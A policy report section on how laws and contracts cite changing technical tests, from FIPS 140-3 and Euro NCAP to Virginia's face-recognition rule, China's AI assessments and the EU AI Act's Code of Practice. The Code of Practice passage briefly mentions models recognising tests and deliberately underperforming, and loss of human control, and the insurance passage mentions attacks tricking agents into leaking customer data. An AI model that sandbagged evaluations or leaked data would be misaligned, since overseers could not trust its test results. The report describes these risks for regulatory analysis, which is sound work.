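NIST replaced the second version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, with FIPS 140-3. NIST (2017) lists the first steps, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives the later schedule:

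| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | NIST announces that it will develop FIPS 140-3 |
| July 2007 | First public draft |
| March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves the standard |
| September 2020 | The programme starts accepting modules for validation under FIPS 140-3 |
| April 2022 | It stops accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2, after a limited extension |
| 21 September 2026 | Last day of active status for FIPS 140-2 certificates |

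Writing and approving the standard took 14 years, and retiring the old one took another seven and a half. The final version refers to the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for most of its content, and a separate series of NIST documents contains updates and additions (NIST, 2019). NIST can therefore change details without asking the Secretary of Commerce to approve a new standard.

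After the end date, the programme moved old modules to a "historical" list, and NIST allows agencies to keep using them only in existing systems. New systems need a module with an active certificate, and the supply of those depended on how quickly the programme could review applications.

Reviews were so slow that only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard by February 2024, according to the consultancy Corsec in *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme then offered interim certificates. The testing laboratory atsec pointed out in *final call to submit for interim validation* that these lasted two years instead of five and gave less assurance because reviewers checked the modules less rigorously.

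Accounts differ on how much this helped. atsec described the queue as much improved by late 2024. Lawlor (2025), in a talk for the testing company Lightship Security, said the measure had not significantly shortened waiting times. He counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and seven validations in August and September, with about 15 people working on the programme. At that rate, the backlog would have taken more than five years to clear. The programme planned simpler reviews for some modules and hoped to eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

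The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from the certificate-tracking project sec-certs shows that an Amazon security module spent at least 377 days on the list of modules in process, more than 300 of them waiting for a review to start. Sec-certs also recorded an Intel module that spent 250 of 341 days waiting. These are only two cases, but in both the wait was far longer than the review.

Validation output has grown since then. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026. Only 23 covered either of two main new algorithms designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. OpenSSL, a widely used software library, added these algorithms in April 2025, but its validated version received a certificate only in November 2026, about 19 months later. Web browsers already use such protection, but a government system that needs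 validated modules may have to wait until its supplier builds the certified version into a product.

Slow validation can also discourage repairs. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, an earlier article on Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, found that 324 of 415 modules validated under FIPS 140-3 had no recorded public update after their first validation. In a comment on the article, Peter Hesse blamed the rules, saying that a vendor that changes the code may face another costly validation and a wait of a year or more. The figure doesn't prove that 324 modules have unrepaired flaws. Many of the certificates were recent, so vendors had had little time to update the modules. But a certificate covers a particular version, and an attacker may learn of a weakness in it the day after it is certified.

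NIST is trying to speed up the process with software that runs tests and reports the results directly. The project was still a demonstration in March, when Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) described its progress.

The cut-off also affected contracts. US defence contractors have to follow the NIST catalogue, frozen at Revision 2, which requires "FIPS-validated cryptography" without naming an edition of FIPS 140. CIQ, a Linux vendor that sells validated software, warned in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that a historical certificate could cause difficulties in an assessment. The Pentagon has since suspended the planned expansion of outside assessments, which makes the question less urgent. Still, a dated reference can evidently change in practice if the document it names depends on a list that someone else updates.

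### Reviewing permits by a deadline

Under the three methods so far, rule-makers change the rule and then decide how to treat existing users. The European Union's 2010 Industrial Emissions Directive instead requires authorities to review the permits of existing installations within a fixed period.

The process starts with a reference document on the "best available techniques" for an industry, such as cement or steel. National experts, companies and environmental organisations exchange data on what existing plants achieve, and a European Commission office in Seville drafts the text. The most important part, the "conclusions", gives the range of emissions that plants can reach with these techniques. Representatives of the member states vote on the conclusions, and the Commission publishes them as a binding decision. Within four years of publication, national authorities have to review the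 permits of plants whose main activity the conclusions cover, update them where necessary and make sure the plants comply.

For large power stations, the Commission adopted the first reference document in 2006 and published new conclusions in August 2017. Permits had to be up to date by August 2021, fifteen years after the first document. The directive's target is to revise each document within eight years, so drafting and negotiation caused most of the delay. The new conclusions were stricter than the directive's minimum. The minimum allowed a large existing coal plant to emit 200 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, while the upper end of the new range for common boilers was 130 as a yearly average.

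Poland, which generates much of its electricity from coal, challenged the Commission's decision. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled it because the Commission had counted the member states' votes under the wrong rules. The Court kept the conclusions in force for up to a year because many operators had already invested in new filters. If the conclusions had lapsed immediately, permits would have lost their legal basis shortly before the deadline because of a procedural mistake. The Commission adopted the conclusions again that November.

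An authority may set a more lenient limit if the plant's location or technical characteristics, or the local environment, would make compliance disproportionately expensive. It has to give reasons. The exception protects old plants that are unusually costly to convert, but it also lets similar plants have different limits in different countries. Even a company that fully complied with its old permit has no general right to keep it.

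### Revising tests on a published schedule

Euro NCAP, an organisation backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, tests new cars and awards up to five stars for safety. Carmakers don't need a rating to sell a car, because legal approval for sale comes through a separate procedure called type approval. Euro NCAP can therefore make its tests harder without a legislature's approval.

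Euro NCAP announces changes to its car safety rating years in advance. A roadmap sets out which technologies the tests will cover, working groups develop the procedures, and the new protocols take effect on a fixed date, after which a car must meet stricter requirements to earn the same number of stars. Euro NCAP added automatic emergency braking to the rating in 2014, with tests for pedestrians from 2016 and for cyclists from 2018. EU law made automatic braking to avoid other vehicles compulsory in new car models in 2022, eight years after the rating began to reward it. Euro NCAP published its plans for the 2026 tests in November 2022 and now intends to revise the protocols every three years instead of every two.

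The regular changes to the tests keep the rating useful. If nearly every car earned five stars, buyers would learn little from the rating, a problem that AI benchmarks have too. But the changes also mean that stars from different years aren't comparable. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adult passengers in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017, mostly because the tests had become stricter while the car had changed little.

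Renault's electric Zoe fell from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021, but the car had also got worse. Renault had replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. A buyer who saw just the two ratings could not tell how much of the fall came from changes to the car and how much from changes to the tests.

Euro NCAP shows the year of each rating and marks ratings as expired after about six years. A company whose car policy requires "five stars" should also specify a test year, because otherwise a car tested under much easier rules might qualify.

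### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed in the case described | Legal certainty | Public control | Those who complied with the old edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of each edition by rulemaking (nuclear code) | About three years for an edition, four months for uncontroversial code cases | High, because the rule identifies the exact text and conditions | Strong. The regulator reviews each provision and takes comments | Plants keep the construction edition they were built to |
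| List of preferred models (air quality) | Five and a half years for AERMOD, thirteen months for the 2024 revision | High for listed models, lower for alternatives | Strong for the list. Officials decide on alternatives | Usually a year to change, and analyses under way can often continue |
| New standard with an end date (cryptography) | Fourteen years to approval, seven and a half more to the cut-off | Clear dates, but doubts where contracts only require "validated" modules | Public comment on the standard. NIST controls later details | Existing systems may keep old modules |
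| Permit review by a deadline (industrial emissions) | Eleven years between documents, then four for permits | High on the deadline, lower on exceptions | Member states vote, and authorities decide on exceptions | They have to adapt within four years unless they obtain an exception |
| Published schedule (car ratings) | A revision every two or three years | Low, since the rating has no legal force and its meaning changes | Weak. The organisation decides | The old rating stands with its year until it expires |

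The times are a poor basis for ranking the five methods because they cover different stages. The figure for the nuclear code starts when ASME publishes an edition, while the one for AERMOD starts with EPA's proposal and leaves out years of earlier development. The times do show where each method loses time, however. Much of the delay in the cryptography programme came from the queue for reviews, after the new standard was ready. EPA spent years improving a model it had already proposed, and the EU spent most of its time agreeing on the content.

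Several regulators update the general rule slowly but have a quicker process for particular cases. A nuclear operator can apply for an alternative without waiting for the next edition, and a company can ask EPA to approve another air-quality model. This works if the applicant can prove its method is at least as good and officials have the time and expertise to check. Proving this is easier for large companies than for small ones.

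### The case for keeping an old edition

A newer edition is not always better. Officials told Bremer that standards bodies often revise on a fixed schedule, so the changes may be too small to justify a rulemaking. A revision can also affect only parts that the agency never adopted, or it can weaken a requirement, as the NRC believed ASME's new text on clamps did. If regulators adopted every edition automatically, they would have to find any weakened requirements after those had become law.

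Switching to a new standard also costs money, even when little changes. NIST said FIPS 140-3 made few major changes to the technical requirements, yet vendors had to have their products validated again, and some then waited a year or more. A government that had kept the old standard longer, with a short list of amendments, might have had more up-to-date modules in use. But FIPS 140-2 dated from 2001, and aligning with an international standard could spare vendors from meeting separate national requirements.

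Stability also makes results comparable. An authority that wants to know whether a town's air has improved over ten years has to use the same model for both years, or part of the difference may come from the software. Companies also need time to recover their investments in equipment. A power station that installed filters to meet one permit can't replace them every time a committee finds a better technique.

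These arguments are weaker when the old method gives wrong results or when people have learned to do well on it without improving in practice, as carmakers did with Europe's old driving cycle. A regulator that is unsure can use Iowa's approach to AERMOD as an easy first check, running the old and new methods on the same cases to see whether any decision would change. If none would, the update can wait for the next regular revision. Otherwise, the regulator still has to find out which method is closer to reality, because the difference may come from a mistake in the new edition.

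## AI tests already named in laws and contracts

Some laws and contracts already make a decision about an AI system depend on a test. Their drafters have faced the same questions of edition, threshold and risk as people who write noise rules. Face recognition is one of the older cases. NIST has tested it since 2000, so a test method was already in use when legislators wanted one.

### Virginia's rule for police face recognition

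In 2022 Virginia allowed its police to use face recognition to investigate crimes and to identify victims and missing people. It was the first US state to require a NIST evaluation for such use, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Under the Code of Virginia's section on campus police, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, the state's purchasing division could approve a product only if NIST had evaluated it in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). The algorithm also needed "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more datasets "relevant to the application", and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

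Developers who take part send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers do not have. There are two main kinds of test. In one-to-one verification, the software scores how similar two photographs are, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database for the faces most similar to the one in a given photograph, such as a picture from a security camera.

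A true positive rate of at least 98% means the software misses no more than 2% of genuine matches. The figure is incomplete without the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly accepts as matches. Software that declared every pair a match would have a true positive rate of 100%. In its one-to-one tests, NIST therefore first fixes the false match rate, for example at one in a million for visa photographs, and then counts the misses. The Virginia law did not mention false matches.

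The purchasing division filled some of the gaps. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required a score of 98% on at least five datasets in the one-to-one test or at least three in the one-to-many test. It set the one-to-many settings at "R=1, T=0". NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) defines R as the number of candidates examined and T as the threshold, and explains that a threshold of zero stands for "investigation". A search therefore counts as successful if the algorithm ranks the right person first, however low the similarity score.

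At that setting, the software always suggests somebody, even if the person in the photograph is not in the database. Suppose detectives search for 100 people, of whom 60 are in the database. An algorithm with a 98% rate ranks the right person first in about 59 of those 60 searches. In the other 40, the first-ranked face is always the wrong person. About 41 of the 100 leads would be wrong, even though the algorithm meets the legal requirement.

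The one-to-one route has a related weakness, because a police search compares one face with many. With a false match rate of one in a million and a database of a million faces, each search would produce about one false match on average, if the comparisons were independent. Virginia limited the harm from such errors by barring police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. It also let suspects use a match as evidence of innocence.

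The directive also did not specify which datasets were relevant to police work. In October 2026, the face recognition vendor Neurotechnology said that NIST reports one-to-one results for six scenarios, including visa, mugshot, border and kiosk images. An algorithm could qualify mainly on photographs of people who were deliberately facing a camera, and those results are a weak guide to its performance on a blurred image from a shop.

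The Code set no numerical limit for "minimal" demographic variation. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 study of demographic differences in nearly 200 algorithms. The study found that false positives often varied between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred, much more than misses did. A true positive rate reflects only misses, so it reveals little about the larger variation in false positives. Official summaries also disagreed on what the law required. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) described the threshold as 98% "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than the text of the Code.

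### When the test changed its name

In 2023 NIST split the FRVT into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The FRTE took over the accuracy tests that Virginia relied on, but the Virginia Code kept the old name. Read literally, the Code would have excluded any algorithm that NIST first tested after the change.

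Officials did not read it that way. The purchasing division still used the old name in its June 2025 approvals, while the Virginia State Police (2024) cited the new one in its annual report. Their interpretation was sensible because NIST stated that participation and submission procedures had not changed. It would have been harder to defend if NIST had also replaced the photographs or the scoring. The words "or any successor evaluation" would have avoided the question.

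NIST tests a particular version of an algorithm, and a developer can submit a new one only every four months. The State Police reported that its supplier updated the algorithms automatically during routine maintenance, so police could be using a version that NIST had not tested. The purchasing division told police departments to confirm with the vendor that they were using the approved algorithm, which left the check to the buyer and the seller.

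Few Virginia police agencies used the approved products. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. In a survey, three of 154 departments said they had used it. Most of the others cited a lack of money or staff, or had never considered it. The State Police stopped using its system in March 2024, and its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) records no searches for 2025.

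The 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026. Campus police, for example, can now buy or use the technology only if a statute expressly authorises it. The act expired before the technology had been used enough to show whether the 98% rule had kept poor software out of investigations.

### China's question banks

China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI services set both a test and pass marks. Since August 2023, the government's Interim Measures for generative AI have required any such service that is offered to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures do not specify how to carry out the assessment, but a national standards committee, TC260, published a method in February 2024 in the technical document TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

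The "T" in the number marks the standard as recommended, so formally it isn't compulsory. But TC260-003 told providers to carry out their assessment according to its requirements when they filed and to submit the report. A provider that wants to launch has little reason to try another method. The main figures in TC260-003 were:

| What the provider tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
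|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

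The 31 risks include content that undermines "core socialist values", such as threats to state power, as well as discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. The provider must check the sampled answers using human reviewers, keywords and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), and at least 90% of the answers must pass each check.

A model could pass the first refusal test by refusing every question about politics, so the second contains questions on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, that the model should normally answer. Virginia's law had no similar check, since it limited misses but not false matches.

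The sample sizes leave some room for luck. A model that would refuse 93% of the forbidden questions in the long run, short of the required 95%, would still pass about one time in ten with a random sample of 300. A more important limitation is that the standard sets the number and subjects of the questions, but the provider writes them. A provider with easier questions will score better, so the results of two companies aren't comparable. The standard is looser than the German noise rules, under which two offices with the same inputs should get nearly the same result.

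The authorities reduce this problem by running their own tests. The provider files its assessment report, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The office examines the material and tests the model before the national administration completes the filing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials put large numbers of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for unclear reasons and took months of guesswork and adjustment to pass. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that companies were preparing between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, at least ten times the minimum in the standard.

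By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. The authorities do not publish their own questions or the number of applications they reject. A company that meets all the published pass marks can still fail the official test and bear the cost of the delay, so the pass marks are best understood as a condition for applying.

### Drafts for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, leaves the numbers open. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" without saying how to measure it. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the method and give those who follow them a presumption of conformity.

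*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses skin cancer detection to show why the choice of measure matters. An app advertised an accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a rare cancer. If 20 of 10,000 users have melanoma, an app that tells everybody they are healthy is right 9,980 times, which is also 99.8%, but it misses every cancer. A second app that finds 18 of the 20 cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy users has an accuracy of only 95%, even though it is more useful to people with melanoma.

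A provider therefore has to choose the measures, weigh them against each other, select representative test data and set a pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each choice involves judging which errors people should have to accept, and they expect the standards to leave most of these judgements to providers.

Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe seven main drafts. The one on quality management, prEN 18286, completed its public enquiry in January 2026. The other six were still working drafts in early 2026. They cover the following subjects:

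- risk management
- logging, transparency and human oversight
- accuracy and robustness
- cybersecurity
- the quality of datasets
- bias

Supporting documents cover tests for particular kinds of system, including computer vision and language processing, and come closest to evaluation protocols. The accuracy draft, prEN 18229-2, is expected to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it is unlikely to contain thresholds, partly because experts do not agree on acceptable error rates.

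The committee also has to define what it means to repeat a test. A noise calculation gives the same result each time, whereas many AI models give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai propose that a test should count as reproducible if the measured property stays stable, even if individual outputs differ. A laboratory would run the test under fixed settings, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the score changed. The provider would supply the test environment so that others could repeat the test.

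To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish the six most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual final formal vote. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission must then cite the standards in the Official Journal.

Meanwhile, companies can use private assessment schemes. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess software that recognises emotions in faces, originally built for an interactive art installation. They examined two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness. The first version failed, partly because its data contained too little information on age and ethnicity to check for fairness. They rebuilt the model with better data, and the new version met the criteria in both areas. The exercise improved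 the product, but they conclude that such a catalogue cannot replace harmonised standards as proof of compliance.

### Common specifications and the postponement

Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Following these specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specification.

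This fallback did not solve the problem in time. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. It cited late standards, common specifications and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
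|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had first proposed to tie the start of the duties to the standards. The duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. These make planning easier for companies, but the duties could again take effect before the standards are ready. If the committee met its target for the end of 2026, companies would have less than a year between citation and the first deadline.

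The delay also affects systems already on sale, because a high-risk system placed on the market before the new date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers units sold later, as long as one unit of the same type and model was sold before that date. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

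Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the new regulation, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can keep this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Until these exist, it must involve an outside assessor. The regulation also instructs the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together.

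### What US agencies put into AI contracts

A buyer can require a test without waiting for a standards committee, as the Pentagon did with NIST's cybersecurity catalogue. The US government's general rules for buying AI have so far been less specific. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which explains how to write the principles into contracts. Agencies ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which summarises how a model was built and tested. Agencies also need a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

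The memorandum does not name a benchmark or a pass mark for neutrality, so two agencies could test the same model with different questions and reach different conclusions. The order provides for contracts that charge the vendor the cost of removing the system if the agency ends the contract for non-compliance. In a dispute over compliance, the contract would work much like a general clause.

A common method may come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre at NIST, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. In March 2026 it formed a partnership with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to develop ways to evaluate AI systems, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it has experience that most purchasing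 offices lack. The purchasing agency also runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several companies. A protocol used there could reach many contracts at once without any change in the law, but the partnership does not require agencies to use a particular test.

### Certification for insurance

Insurers need to estimate how often AI systems fail, and some have chosen not to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for damage connected with generative AI. If a business's AI customer-service agent invents a refund policy, its ordinary liability insurance may not pay.

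The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up founded to insure AI agents, links insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor checks a company's controls, and testers try to make its agent fail, for example by tricking it into revealing customer data. They repeat the tests at least every three months, and a certificate lasts a year. In early 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on an AIUC-1 certification that involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

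AIUC revises the standard every quarter, far more often than ISO or CEN could. An insurance contract usually lasts a year, so the parties can adopt the latest edition at renewal without a long transition. The insurer also has a financial reason to make the test predictive, since it pays if a certified agent causes losses. Fire insurers had a similar interest in the 1890s, when they supported the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

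But the company that writes AIUC-1 also sells insurance to those who pass, which gives it a reason to certify generously while claims are rare. Fire and car insurers can check their assumptions against decades of losses, but AI agents are too new for that, and there is no public evidence yet that certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than others.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

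For several years, one of the most valuable contracts in the AI industry, between Microsoft and OpenAI, depended on a threshold that nobody had a test for. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI.

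This gave the decision to one of the two interested parties. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could have kept its most valuable technology from Microsoft. The definition could not settle a dispute either, because it does not say which jobs count, how to compare a system with a human worker or how large the majority has to be. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition, under which AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. That figure is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but a company could earn that much from a system that is far from general, or build a general one and earn less.

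When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The consequences also became smaller. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel's decision.

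The date still affected how much OpenAI owed Microsoft. News reports put Microsoft's share of revenue at 20%, so on yearly revenue of $30 billion, a decision one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $6 billion. The companies did not publish who would sit on the panel, what evidence it would examine or which tests it would use. An expert panel can resolve a disagreement without a fixed protocol, as an arbitrator does in a construction dispute, but the parties can't predict the result when they sign.

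The panel never had to decide, because in April 2026 the companies revised the agreement again and removed the link between the payments and AGI. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of technical progress, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032.

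## What rules for frontier AI require of evaluations

Microsoft and OpenAI could drop the AGI threshold from their contract, but legislators who regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have had to set thresholds before good tests exist. Rules in the European Union, California and New York, and two US federal initiatives, now depend on evaluations of such models. Most of them specify which developers must test and report, but let developers choose the tests and decide what result is too dangerous.

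### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, for example to public health or security. The article doesn't specify a method for the protocols, who should run the tests, or what counts as a bad result.

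Most of the detail is in a voluntary document, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and other groups, and the EU published it in July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

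Signatories must use evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as the best method at the time, so a developer can't meet the requirement just by copying its competitors. The definition resembles the one in Germany's Kalkar decision. A less advanced method is enough if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a developer may not need an expensive laboratory study if its model fails simple chemistry questions however hard testers try to get correct answers.

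The code also requires scientific rigour, which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. If a test has a model try to break into a simulated company network, internal validity means that the result is accurate for that simulation. This requires enough repeated runs and test material that the model didn't see in training. External validity is how well the result predicts what the model would do outside the test. A developer can support it by documenting how the simulation differs from a real network, which may have staff watching for intruders. Reproducibility means that another team gets a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions.

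Developers can show reproducibility by having their evaluations repeated independently, by giving their test data and code to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, or by using "technical model evaluation standards". Under a recital, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. A shared protocol could therefore gain influence without a change to the code's text, much as a new edition of a standard does under an undated reference.

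Appendix 3 covers how to run the tests. Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance so that a test does not underestimate it. The elicitation must match the skill of people who might misuse the model and the tools the model is likely to have in use. Developers must also reduce the risk that a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Test teams need access to the version with the fewest safety measures, because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests shows little about what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

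Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for models that are about as safe as an earlier one. The second is for a developer that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. The developer must then treat the missing outside test as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

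| Subject | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four listed risks, plus any others the developer identifies | The scenarios and their level of detail |
| Method | At least state of the art, including some open-ended testing | The benchmarks, tasks and studies |
| Time | 20 business days as a guide for most tests | Whether a particular test needs more |
| Threshold | Measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
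| Uncertainty | A safety margin | The size of the margin |
| Reporting | Methods, scores and at least five random samples from each relevant test | Which tests are relevant |

The threshold and uncertainty rows allow the most variation. German wind-farm guidance gives a formula for the margin, so two authorities with the same data get the same figure. Under the code, one developer might set its cyberattack tier at a 50% success rate on a test network and another at 70%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would need extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Each company must justify its tiers to the AI Office, which can object, but the code gives the office no figure to compare them with.

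### The safe reference model

A developer can skip some of this work if a new model is no more dangerous than an existing one. The code calls the existing model a "safe reference model". It must have been on the market before the code appeared or have completed the full assessment. The developer must also know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. The developer foresees no materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error. And no known difference between the two, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.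 If it qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report or update the report every six months.

This is the closest thing in the code to a pass mark, with the reference model's score as the limit. It avoids having to say how much hacking skill is too much, but the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose the reference model solves 96 of 200 hacking tasks (48%) and the new model solves 102 (51%). If the results are independent, the new model could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points worse to 13 points better. With 2,000 tasks and the same percentages, the range would be roughly from no difference to 6 points better.

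A small benchmark makes it easier to claim that two models are equal. Samwald and colleagues address this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, but they don't specify the number of tasks or the width of the margin. Small gains in capability could also add up, because the code lets developers disregard those that don't materially increase the risk, and a new model that has been through its own assessment can become the reference for the next one.

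### How the code stays current

Each signatory to the code writes a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces risks. Once it has placed a model on the market, it must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework still works, for instance after a serious incident. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

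Reports on individual models have a shorter cycle. A developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months if their abilities or behaviour have changed. It must also update the report if new findings substantially weaken the external validity of its tests. For example, a company that learns its cyber benchmark no longer predicts real attacks can't keep citing the old score, although the company is usually the first to judge whether the benchmark has stopped being predictive.

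According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the code is a temporary way to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards are ready. Only those standards would bring a presumption of conformity. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. According to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

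A developer that doesn't sign the voluntary code has to show by other means that it complies with the law. The Commission suggests that it compare its measures with the code's, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code influences even the companies that reject it, much as the Commission's compute guidelines do.

The guidelines also acknowledge that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and that the AI Office may have to work out a common approach. The Act has required "standardised protocols" since August 2025, so the duty took effect before those meant to run the tests had agreed on how to run them.

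### Calculating training compute

Whether Article 55 applies to a model usually depends on the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Above it, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The annex to the Commission's guidelines gives a formula for each way of estimating the total, C. The first formula uses the hardware:

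C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, or the average share of that speed the chips reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The peak speed comes from a data sheet, so utilisation is usually the input that requires judgement.

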